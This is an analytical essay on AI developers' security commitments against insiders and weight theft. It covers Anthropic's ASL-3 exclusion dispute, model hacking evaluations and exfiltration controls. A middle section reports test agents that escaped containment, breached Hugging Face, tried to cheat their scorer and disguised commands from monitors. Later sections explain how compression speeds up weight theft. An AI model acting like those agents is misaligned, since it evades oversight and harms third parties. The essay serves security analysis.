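Anthropic designed ASL-3 to protect the weights from its own employees as well as from outsiders, but it excluded some employees in a footnote. On 14 May 2025 it widened that exclusion to everyone who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. Eight days later it activated ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4. Critics objected to the change, and in November 2025 another dispute began over whether the exclusion also covers staff at the cloud companies that run Claude.

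### How the wording changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) took effect on 31 March. In its footnote on employees, Anthropic promised to "mitigate most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic didn't define this group, but the phrase suggests skilled employees whom a foreign government has recruited or coerced.

In version 2.2, six weeks later, Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic insider risk" only. It excluded state-compromised insiders of any skill, and it also excluded a new category, sophisticated insiders. It defined the two kinds of insider by their access:

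- A basic insider does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights.
- A sophisticated insider has persistent access to those systems or can request time-limited access.

"Sophisticated" here refers to an insider's access, not their skill. An engineer who can request an hour on a server that runs Claude is a sophisticated insider even if she has never hacked anything, while a talented hacker in the sales department who has no such access is a basic one. The definitions also overlap, because an employee who could request access but hasn't done so fits both. Anthropic presumably meant to count that employee only as sophisticated, since it mentions requests in that definition.

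| Employee | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Has no access to the systems and acts alone | In scope | In scope |
| Has or can request access and acts alone | In scope, as part of "most insider risk" | Out of scope |
| Works for a state, without unusual skill | In scope by the footnote, out of scope by the main text | Out of scope |
| Works for a state and is highly skilled | Out of scope | Out of scope |

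The third row is inconsistent because the main text of both versions also excluded states that target Anthropic by compromising an insider, so the wider wording on state-compromised insiders probably changed little. The important change was in the second row, which covers employees who have access to the weights and might steal them out of greed, anger or conviction.

ASL-3 falls short of RAND's SL3 on insider threats, since SL3 should stop a disgruntled employee as well as a crime syndicate. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could meet ASL-3 with little protection against the employees best placed to steal the weights. It may well have guarded against them anyway, and it said it would keep strengthening these protections as it prepared for higher security levels.

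### Anthropic's reasons and the critics' reply

On the last page of version 2.2, Anthropic gave two reasons why its main weapons threshold did not require protection against these insiders. It considered a universal jailbreak more likely than theft to lead to mass misuse, and it judged that the "relatively small number of employees" who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk.

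The first reason is convincing for an employee who quietly sells one copy to a competitor, but less so for one who posts the weights online, since everyone then has an unguarded model and Anthropic can't fix the leak as it could fix a jailbreak. The second reason is incomplete. A small group is easier to vet and watch than a large one, but one member can steal the weights alone, and an employee with access has already passed most of the defences an outside hacker would have to break.

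Anthropic would have had a stronger argument if it had said that the measures that would stop a determined colleague, such as two-person approval and encryption during use, can slow down researchers and engineers who need to work with the weights. A company might reasonably accept some risk from a few trusted people while its models can help only novices. Anthropic didn't give this reason in its explanation, though it may have been part of the decision.

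The critics objected mainly to the timing. A change this late suggested to them that Anthropic could not meet the old requirement and had weakened it to avoid breaking it. The circumstances fit that suspicion. Before Anthropic could declare that it met ASL-3, it had to argue in an internal report that its safeguards were good enough, and under version 2.1 that report would have had to cover employees with access to the weights.

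Anthropic may also have had an innocent reason for the change, if its staff noticed while writing the report that the footnote promised more than they had intended. Anthropic published the change with its reasons, and the policy did not prohibit lowering a standard before it applied. Still, when a developer narrows a requirement in the week before it takes effect, outsiders have less reason to rely on the next one. The rewording of the CB-2 weapons threshold a year later raised the same problem.

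The critics also thought that ASL-3 security was far too weak for models that can do AI research. Anthropic answered that the danger at its first research threshold was sabotage by the model itself. This answer does not address the risk that an engineer could sell such a model to someone who will use it to build a more dangerous one. The critics acknowledged that other companies' security commitments were worse.

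### What insiders have taken

Employees of AI companies have stolen valuable secrets, though the best-documented cases do not involve the weights of a frontier model. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. US prosecutors first charged him in 2024, accusing him of taking more than 500 confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while he secretly worked with companies in China. They said he copied text into a notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account over about a year.

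Nobody could copy a terabyte of weights into a notes application, but Ding's job gave him access to the files, so he did not need to break in. If the files had been weights, he would have been a sophisticated insider under Anthropic's definition, and ASL-3 would not have required security that could stop him.

In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential information about its Grok models before he left to join OpenAI. Allegations in a lawsuit are much weaker evidence than a conviction, but the case illustrates an ordinary motive for theft. Competitors constantly recruit from one another, and an engineer's knowledge is worth more to a new employer if the engineer also brings files.

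Weights from the French company Mistral AI leaked in January 2024, when a compressed copy of one of its models appeared online. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. Mistral had shared the model fairly freely, so the leak is little evidence of how safe well-guarded weights are, but it shows that another company's employee can leak a developer's weights.

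### Habryka's argument about cloud companies

Anthropic relies on other companies to run Claude for many of its customers. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that this put Anthropic in breach of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). He had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument one or two months before publishing it in November.

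Habryka started from the list of attackers that ASL-3 covers, which includes corporate espionage teams. Anthropic made no exception for teams at the companies that host its weights. Customers could use Claude in many of Amazon's and Google's cloud regions, so he inferred that many of their ordinary data centres held copies of the weights. Microsoft announced on the day of his post that it would offer Claude too.

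Habryka then asked what would happen if a senior executive at one of these companies ordered a team to take the weights. The team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. It could alter the access logs, or redirect network traffic so that a new copy of Claude started on a machine it controlled. Someone with physical access to a machine can usually read its memory, and preventing this is extremely difficult. Anthropic had published a paper on the protections needed, but Habryka noted that most of them were not yet standard practice in data centres. He concluded that Anthropic was probably not "highly protected" against these teams, although ASL-3 requires it to be.

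Habryka objected to this, without calling it reckless, because he thought a published commitment should mean something. He wasn't sure that strong security at Anthropic was even good for the world. In a postscript he guessed that Microsoft's data centres were less secure than Amazon's and Google's and so might let in other attackers as well, but he gave no evidence and said he was not at all confident.

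The weakest part of the argument is the motive. Habryka estimated a chance of about 50% that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, but only about 6% that any of them would think an attempt worth the risk in the following year. He compared the resulting scandal to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, which was also a serious and foolish crime, yet a large company committed it.

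In a related exchange on Twitter, he imagined a company whose share price depends 30% on whether it has the best model. Stealing a competitor's weights would raise its chance of having the best model by 10 percentage points, which is worth 3% of the company's value on average. With a 10% chance of getting caught, the theft would pay only if getting caught cost less than 30% of the company's value. That might be true for the shareholders, but the executives would also have to consider prison. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic, which gives them a reason not to damage it, although Google competes with it.

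Habryka's better reply was that motive didn't matter, because Anthropic had promised protection against a class of attackers whether or not they were likely to attack. If it thought cloud companies would never attack, it could have said so in the policy.

### Anthropic's reply

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied under the post that Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to all the environments where it deployed models, with no exceptions for cloud companies. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships.

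Habryka asked whether this meant that none of the cloud companies could extract the weights even with a senior executive's backing. If so, he said, Anthropic was keeping its commitment. According to Habryka, Clinton replied briefly that the May 2025 update addressed the concern because it had excluded sophisticated insiders. Clinton added comments off the record that may have contained more reassurance, but in public he relied on the exclusion and did not claim that the cloud companies would fail to extract the weights.

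Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, made the same argument at more length. He said the May update put Habryka's scenario outside the policy. He counted anyone with authorised access as an insider, whoever employed them, and pointed to a definition from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. He thought this was a natural category because all such people are hard to defend against for similar reasons, and because a company has its own interest in keeping the group small and vetted.

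Karnofsky also doubted that the cloud companies had teams for stealing from their partners, or that executives would approve a theft at AI's level of capability at the time. At ASL-3 he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and he thought security that could keep out most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain them.

### Who counts as an insider

Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's reading would exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the standard. Habryka and the people he had asked had assumed 50 to 100. Both figures are Habryka's, and Anthropic has not published a count. Karnofsky replied that he did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and that people inside Anthropic would outnumber those outside it.

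The number of people with access could matter a great deal. If each person had a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year (an invented figure), the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 0.5% to 1% with 50 to 100 people, and about 18% to 26% with 2,000 to 3,000.

But a technician who can walk up to a server is much less likely to steal the weights than an engineer who works with them every day. If each technician had a one-in-a-million chance, 3,000 of them would add only 0.3 percentage points to the risk of theft. Karnofsky guessed that stealing the weights would be quite difficult for people who could log in to the same machines but had no authorised access to the weights, though he wasn't confident of this. If he was right, the number of people with access to the machines is much less alarming than it looks.

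His explanation created a new problem for Anthropic, however. He said he had understood "sophisticated insider" to mean someone with authorised access to the weights themselves. The policy refers to access to *systems that process* the weights, and Karnofsky wrote that he did not know why, even after asking around. Each reading has a cost:

- If access to the systems is enough, the exclusion may cover a large number of data-centre staff, and ASL-3 does not have to stop them from stealing the weights.
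- If only authorised access to the weights counts, few people at the cloud companies are sophisticated insiders. The rest are back in scope, and Anthropic has to be highly protected against an espionage team made up of them.

Habryka chose the second reading and argued that it put Anthropic in breach again. He thought Anthropic could avoid the breach only by treating the cloud companies' chief executives as having authorised access. It would then seem that one of them could download Claude's weights and study how Anthropic had designed the model, without Anthropic counting it as a security incident.

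The text better supports Habryka's reading of "insider". Anthropic attached the footnote to the words "internal employees" in its list of attackers, and it mentioned only employees when it explained the change. It covered partners in a separate rule, which requires it to document how its models will meet the ASL-3 criteria even in a partner's environment with different safeguards. Together, these passages suggest that the exclusion does not cover a technician at Amazon.

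The argument for Anthropic's reading is that the definitions depend on what someone can access and do not mention an employer. Security specialists often count contractors and suppliers as insiders. One commenter found that RAND had used the phrase "insider threats (e.g., company employees)", which implies that there are other kinds, but added that RAND mentions only employees nearly everywhere else.

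Habryka said that everyone he had asked outside Anthropic, between five and fifteen people, agreed with him, but people he knows are not a neutral sample. He was only 75% confident that an impartial judge would side with him, which seems about right.

### Whether Anthropic broke its policy

Even if Habryka is right about the word, he has not shown a breach of the standard. He had no inside knowledge of how Anthropic protects its weights in other companies' data centres, and some of what he described would depend on arrangements that neither company would publish. The standard also requires a high level of protection against *most* attackers, and a team with an executive's order and physical access to the building is an unusually strong attacker.

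Habryka may also have dismissed too quickly Anthropic's exclusion of about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing. He objected that the cloud companies have no state behind them, would not need a new attack based on unknown flaws, and could hardly be among only ten organisations with that much ability. But the exclusion depends on a group's resources and abilities, whatever method it would use, and state-level resources are enough without state backing. Google and Microsoft probably spend more on security than many governments, and both employ people to find unknown flaws. Excluding the companies for their resources and abilities is more natural than calling their staff insiders, but Anthropic didn't give this reason in its public replies, and it would not cover a technician acting alone.

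Under version 2.2, Anthropic would resolve unintentional ambiguities in the policy by following the judgement of its Responsible Scaling Officer or chief executive, and would aim to clarify them in the next update. Anthropic could therefore adopt Karnofsky's reading and comply with the policy. An outsider who had relied on the list of attackers would then have had less protection than the wording suggested, and could not have known this until somebody asked.

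Anthropic probably wrote the list without working out how it applied to the companies hosting Claude. Habryka suggested an explicit exception for the major cloud companies or, failing that, a different word or a clear definition. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the passage.

The next version, in February 2026, replaced the whole policy. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3 A Matter of Trust*, a commentary on the replacement, quotes Habryka's view that the old policy was "obviously unworkable" and that Anthropic should never have published it. Karnofsky had concluded from the dispute that the policy was more detailed than was wise. The new version has much less detail, which makes it harder to tell whether Anthropic is breaking it and what it protects against.

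In version 3.4, Anthropic defines neither kind of insider and mentions the distinction only in the list of past changes. Because Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, the minimum presumably still includes the 2025 exclusion. At the lowest weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that the industry guard against opportunistic theft, which is close to what Karnofsky had said was enough.

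### Insiders up to the chief executive

Anthropic recommends that a developer whose model reaches the automated research threshold make a strong argument that even malicious insiders "with maximal levels of access" would not gain significant help in causing a catastrophe. This is the reverse of the 2025 exclusion. The controls would have to restrain employees and contractors, including the most privileged engineers and the chief executive.

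An insider can misuse a model without stealing its weights. Developers' internal tools are often less restricted than their public products, and someone with enough access could modify a model without permission. If a model could replace the whole research staff, a chief executive who controlled it could use it for a secret project without persuading any researchers to help. Anthropic therefore recommends a written policy on what staff may use the models for, backed by monitoring, access controls and the division of sensitive work so that no one person can reach all of it.

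All this is only a recommendation to the industry. Under Anthropic's own plan, AI systems would search its development logs for problems including "concerning behavior by insiders", where insiders can be AI systems as well as people. Logs can deter a thief and help investigators afterwards, but they don't stop anyone from copying the weights unless somebody reacts in time.

It is also awkward for a company to restrain the chief executive who runs it. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. Staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously, and if a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. Anthropic sets no matching rule for reports about the chief executive,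 though the board gets quarterly updates on all reports. An outside reviewer must examine the risk report for a model at this threshold if the public version leaves out important information. That review checks the reasoning in the risk report more than an executive's daily conduct.

As Anthropic has grown, it has narrowed employees' access to its risk reports. Until July 2026 it had to share complete reports with all staff who had regular clearance. It now has to share them with at least 200 employees and gives the rest a version with small redactions, because some of the information is too sensitive to share across a company of its size. According to Mathur, Anthropic has also set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Their stated purpose is to hinder hackers, but restricting employees' access would also reduce the number who could steal from them.

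Amodei also wants the law to require independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access like that of employees. This would add insiders who, like some cloud staff, work for someone else but can see a great deal. A policy that defines insiders by employer would not cover them, so Anthropic will need a clearer definition than the one it had in 2025.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's High controls, which include limits on staff access, address internal as well as external adversaries. OpenAI excludes no group of employees, unlike Anthropic in 2025, but it also doesn't promise to stop any particular group, so its framework gives no basis for an argument like Habryka's. OpenAI rents much of its computing power from other companies, so the same question arises about their staff.

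The measures against insiders in Google's SL2+ standard may include background checks on staff with sensitive access. These checks target the people Anthropic left out, but Google does not say how capable an insider SL2+ should stop. Google owns many of the data centres that run its models, so it has less reason to fear a cloud provider's espionage team. Its data-centre staff are employees, so any insider programme should cover them without a dispute over whether they count as insiders. Owning the data centres does not remove the insider risk, as Ding's uploads from inside Google show.

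## How models that can hack change the requirement

Anthropic, Google and RAND sort attackers largely by their skill, staff and money. A model that can hack lets a small group do work that used to need a larger one, so as models get better at hacking, more groups become able to steal weights. More groups also have a reason to try, because they can use a stolen copy for further break-ins.

These effects multiply. If ten groups could seriously attempt to steal a developer's weights, each has a 10% chance of trying in a given year, and one attempt in twenty succeeds, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 5%. If better hacking models double all three of these invented numbers, the chance rises to about 33%, even though the developer's defences haven't changed.

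A developer's security can therefore become inadequate even if it trains no new models. The frameworks base security requirements on what the protected model can do, but the danger also depends on which models attackers have. If one company releases a model that is better at hacking, every other company's weights may become easier to steal. RAND's scale allows for this in principle, because SL3 means stopping an OC3 attacker, whose $1 million budget buys more hacking as models improve. But RAND's lists of measures date from 2024, so a developer that only follows the lists could fall below the security level it claims.

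OpenAI has partly connected models' hacking ability to the protection of their weights. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced stronger weight protections and encryption for the company's more capable models, because OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a test called The Last Ones, in which a model has to take over a simulated company network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them.

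AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model, announced in April 2026, was the first to finish. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports results from May, in which a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three.

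With so few attempts, the difference between three and six could easily be due to chance. But the newer version also completed AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, in three of ten attempts.

AISI also measures how long a hacking task models can complete reliably. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks on every attempt, so those tasks can no longer measure its limit.

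The simulations are easier than real attacks. AISI told the model to attack and gave it access to the network. Nobody was defending the network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended systems, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. But the model's performance was still improving when it reached AISI's compute limit, so an attacker willing to spend more would probably get better results.

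The simulated attack's twenty hours is also short compared with a serious attempt to steal weights. In three months, the ten professionals in RAND's OC3 class would work roughly 4,800 hours, 240 times as long.

### The attack on Hugging Face

An accident in July 2026 provided evidence from real systems. OpenAI was testing how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never intended to release, could exploit software flaws. To measure their full ability, it ran them without the safeguards its customers' versions have. The models worked as agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, inside closed test environments with no direct internet access.

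According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents found previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, and from 8 July they used the service to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July they ran commands on 41 of its servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single foothold to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

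OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they tried to find out how OpenAI scored the test so that they could cheat. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and some agents refused to take part.

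OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents getting forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to the same kind of test and decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July, they discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the software service, but OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests two days later. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged their role on 21 July.

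The public accounts do not show whether the agents reached any developer's weights. OpenAI's summary of what the agents obtained at Hugging Face lists credentials, limited internal data and the code repositories, but no weights. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models, according to The Record.

What happened on OpenAI's own systems is less certain. On 19 July, agents running another unreleased model gained administrator control of a cluster of OpenAI's research machines, along with login tokens for the service that stores its passwords and keys. OpenAI later moved the weights of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack into restricted storage and removed copies from their original locations. This looks like a precaution against further use of the model, and is not evidence that anyone took it. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the compromise of OpenAI's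 systems, so the public must rely mostly on OpenAI's account, though OpenAI says outside advisers checked its key findings.

### Attackers inside the perimeter

OpenAI's agents started inside a security perimeter meant to keep outsiders away from sensitive systems, and they had working credentials that OpenAI had given them. OpenAI had blocked their direct route to the internet, but they could still use a shared service that had its own connection. OpenAI concluded that it needed several independent controls for each security goal. RAND's higher levels already require several independent layers of security, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

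The incident was a poor test of how well OpenAI protects weights, because the agents were looking for information about scoring, not weights. One private file they downloaded was 731 megabytes, and the weights of Kimi K3 are more than 2,000 times that size. A limit on outgoing data might stop a transfer that large even after an attacker has broken in. The agents also had resources that a thief might lack, including 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online and the computing power of a frontier developer.

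OpenAI later found that its normal ChatGPT setup could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test. This offers some reassurance about the agents its customers use, but not about stolen weights.

Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In its own tests, AISI found 19 cases in which models launched unsanctioned attacks on real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5, according to Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

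### What remains of the ten groups

The ten or so non-state groups that ASL-3 leaves out were set apart partly by their ability to build new attacks from unknown flaws. The July agents found unknown flaws in software at both OpenAI and Hugging Face within weeks, so this ability no longer does much to distinguish those groups from others with unrestricted use of a strong enough model. Few groups have such access so far, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) predicts that many other models, including open ones, will soon be about as capable.

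ASL-3 still has to stop criminals without state-level resources, even if a model finds previously unknown flaws for them. The standard becomes much harder to meet as models improve, even though its wording stays the same. Anthropic can't rely on its 2025 conclusion that it met the standard, because these criminals may now have much better tools. It would need to test its defences again, with attackers who use current models.

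### Whether defenders keep up

Defenders can use these models too. AISI notes that defenders have reported significant advances in finding flaws. Hugging Face used AI models to investigate the July intrusion, and OpenAI has since used its own models to search for weaknesses in its critical infrastructure. A frontier developer can also use each new model without restrictions before outsiders get access. It can therefore look for flaws in its own systems first, which is the best reason to think that security can keep pace.

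But finding a flaw helps defenders only if they fix it in time. After the compromise in early July, OpenAI blocked the known routes through its software service, but the agents found new ones within days of the restart. An attacker needs only one working route. Developers can often repair their own software quickly, but they depend on suppliers and cloud companies to fix other weaknesses, and replacing hardware can take months or years.

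Safeguards against misuse can also hinder defenders. Hugging Face's team first tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but The Record reports that the models' safety filters blocked the work. The team switched to an open-weight model on its own machines. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders more access. This is a sensible fix, but it would have been more useful before the attack.

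OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads agents' reasoning as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI made the claim with hindsight, and its staff had already let a test continue after an alert in June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. This rule may help as much as the monitoring.

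Using a model for defence also creates a risk, because the model may need access to code, logs and internal systems. That access gives it some of the opportunities for misuse that an employee has.

### AI systems as insiders

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had standards for both "containment" and security. They were meant to address theft by people and a model copying its own weights out of the company, although Anthropic required little against self-copying at ASL-3. Its October 2024 policy replaced them with standards for security alone.

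In version 3.4, Anthropic counts AI systems as insiders only in its monitoring plan for the automated research threshold, not in a standard for protecting weights. Models that might commit sabotage could appear before that threshold is reached, and for these Anthropic recommends that developers divide up their internal systems, restrict what models can do and review code. These measures would also make it harder for a model to steal weights.

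Anthropic's 2025 distinction between basic and sophisticated insiders does not fit AI agents well. An agent in a closed test environment has no access to the systems that process weights, so it resembles a basic insider. But the July agents gained administrator access that nobody had given them. A model could also help steal the weights for an employee with no access to them and little technical skill. If that employee can use an internal model with few safeguards, the distinction matters much less.

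A company can vet its employees and threaten them with dismissal or prosecution, but these measures do nothing to deter a model. The number of agents is a problem too. If a developer ran 100,000 agents a day and only one in a million tried to take the weights, it would still face about 36 attempts a year. (Both figures are invented, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests alone.)

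Developers have an important advantage over AI insiders because they can record nearly everything an agent does and stop it at any time. This advantage depends on accurate records. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, Wijk and colleagues found that an agent had successfully disguised the command it was running, though all the cases they saw were small. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see, so the two accounts may describe different records. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, whereas a model trying to steal weights would have more reason to deceive the people investigating it. A developer that relies on logs to catch such a model needs to store them where its agents cannot alter them.

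## The controls that protect the weights

An attacker can get into an AI company through an employee's device, a supplier's software, a break-in or threat at an office, or a badly configured cloud server. Once inside, the attacker has to expand that limited access to reach the weights, and then get the weights out. Anthropic considered these six parts of an attack when it prepared for ASL-3 in 2025. It added more than 100 controls and described the main ones in its May 2025 report, so a reader can follow the weights from the training cluster to the machines that serve customers.

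### Code on the training cluster

Someone who can alter the software on the machines that train a model can use it to copy the weights, so Anthropic controls who can change the code. In its most sensitive code repositories, it requires extra reviews of some changes, makes named teams responsible for critical parts, and accepts only changes with a cryptographic signature, which proves which key approved them.

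These rules slow a hacker who has stolen a password, or an employee who hopes to add harmful code unnoticed. They are weaker against an attacker who controls an engineer's unlocked laptop, because the laptop may sign whatever the attacker submits. Reviewers also have to recognise harmful code, which a skilled attacker would disguise as an ordinary mistake. Anthropic uses Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files. This saves time but gives a model some influence over the software around its own weights.

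Much of the code comes from outside the company, so Anthropic scans outside packages for problems and verifies that they are authentic. It also checks signatures on the programs it builds and buys hardware only from vetted suppliers. These controls help against criminals who publish a fake package and wait for companies to install it, but they help less if the attacker has broken into a real supplier, because the malicious update then arrives with a valid signature. Scanning also tends to miss flaws that nobody has reported, such as those OpenAI's agents escaped through in July 2026.

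### Laptops and permission to reach the weights

Anthropic's computers run only approved programs and have software that looks for signs of an intrusion. Anthropic claims only that this blocks "less sophisticated malware", so it should stop amateurs and many ordinary criminals but not a team that can exploit a flaw in an approved program. It also does little to stop an employee from misusing an approved program, such as the notes application in Linwei Ding's case, which most companies would allow.

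An employee who needs access to the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. This control protects against an attacker with one stolen account and against an employee acting alone. The 2025 standard did not cover the threat from employees who can request such access, so in this respect the company did more than it had promised.

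How much the second approval helps depends on how carefully people give it. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of taking over any one employee's account. If the attacker needs two accounts and the attempts are independent, the chance falls to 1%. But if the attacker only has to send a plausible request from one account, and colleagues approve half of such requests without checking, the chance is 5%. (These numbers are invented.)

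The time limit reduces the number of accounts worth stealing at any moment. If 100 people each need access for two hours in a 40-hour week, an average of five have it at once. A 2026 incident shows the danger of access that stays open. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. The route stayed open for several weeks, though the contractors took no weights.

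Requiring a second person to approve access to the weights fails if two employees work together. The requirement may also not apply to the machines that serve customers, which have to load the weights without an employee asking each time, so an attacker who takes over one of these machines may never have to request access.

To make it harder to move from an ordinary account to a powerful one, Anthropic divides its network into sections, limits each person's access by role and ends idle sessions. It also sets up decoy systems that no legitimate user has a reason to open. Decoys work better against an intruder who has to explore the network than against a former employee who knows it. Anthropic protects its offices with several layers of physical security and destroys old storage media securely.

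Anthropic acknowledged that it still had to resolve and reduce "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls. It did not say how many there were or whether any affected the weights. Each exception could let an attacker get around a control that otherwise works.

### Weights on other companies' machines

Anthropic requires companies that host Claude to have equivalent controls. They must use multi-factor authentication, have several people review code, limit access by role, and keep Anthropic's systems logically separate from others. They must also check software for tampering, guard against insiders, log access, test their defences, and control who can approve deploying a model.

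Anthropic's summary of these duties does not mention limits on outbound data, but Anthropic says the summary is incomplete. The duties should slow an outside hacker or an ordinary technician about as much as Anthropic's own controls do. They are weakest against the hosting company, which owns the machines and employs the people who check them. Habryka and Anthropic disagreed over whether ASL-3 has to cover those people.

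Confidential computing is meant to reduce this dependence on the host. Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or while they travel over a network. To run the model, however, a machine has to decrypt them, and anyone with full control of the machine can then read them from its memory. With confidential computing, the process is different:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area that even the machine's operating system cannot read.
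2. The chip produces a signed statement of which software is running in that area.
3. The developer's key server compares the statement with the version it has approved, and releases the decryption key only if they match.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside the protected area and runs the model there.

Confidential computing would help most against a cloud company's administrators and against criminals who have taken over the host's software. It offers less protection against someone who can attach probes to the hardware, and the developer has to trust the chip's maker. It also fails if an attacker exploits a flaw in the approved software, because the attacker is then working inside the protected area.

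Confidential computing is one of RAND's SL4 measures. Habryka's remarks about data centres suggest that it was not yet standard practice in late 2025. Some Nvidia chips can check that only authorised software runs on them, but *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) notes that not every server that runs models has such features. Anthropic's ASL-3 report lists encryption but does not specify whether it covers weights in use. OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework mentions encryption only "at rest and in transit".

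### Limiting how fast data can leave

An attacker who gets past all these controls still has to move a very large file. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a 2024 post by Ryan Greenblatt, proposed limiting the total data that a developer's servers can send out. If the limit is low enough, even an attacker who completely controls the servers cannot get the weights out in a reasonable time.

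The time a theft takes is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. At 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second, sending one terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 10 megabits (10 million bits) per second, it takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days. Security staff who need a day to notice and stop a theft would be too late with the faster connection but would have more than a week to spare with the slower one.

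Anthropic used limits of this kind for ASL-3, but called them preliminary and considered them more experimental than its other new controls. It did not publish the speed. It expected the limits to become low enough over time to make it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed, so they were presumably not that low in May 2025. Setting the limits had already helped Anthropic detect intruders, because it had to find out how data was leaving its systems.

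A limit on how fast data can leave the network slows any thief who uses the network, including a state. It does nothing against someone who carries a drive out of the building. An attacker with enough control over the network might also raise the limit or turn it off, so RAND's SL4 calls for hardware to enforce it. The limit protects only large files, because a password or a decryption key is small enough to leave in a fraction of a second.

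### How compression shortens a theft

A thief can compress the weights before sending them. Lossless compression helps only a little. Cloudflare's *Unweight* describes a system that makes weights up to 15–22% smaller without changing the model's outputs. A thief can compress the weights further by accepting a damaged copy and repairing it with more training after the theft.

Brown and colleagues report compressing a model with 1.5 billion parameters about 16 times, though the reduction they give, from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, is closer to 14 times. After a repair that used about 0.01% as much text as the original training, the compressed model scored 54.9% on a general knowledge test, compared with 56.5% for the original.

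A larger model, with 7 billion parameters, did much worse. Compressing it a little over 10 times lowered its score from 70.5% to 48.5%, although the researchers used only a twentieth as much text to repair it. They also suggest that a model with 70 billion parameters could be compressed 160 times, but this is much less certain because they measured how closely the compressed weights matched the originals and did not fully test the model's abilities.

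| One terabyte of weights | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| 22% smaller | 1.7 hours | 7.2 days |
| 4 times smaller | 33 minutes | 2.3 days |
| 16 times smaller | 8 minutes | 14 hours |
| 160 times smaller | 50 seconds | 1.4 hours |

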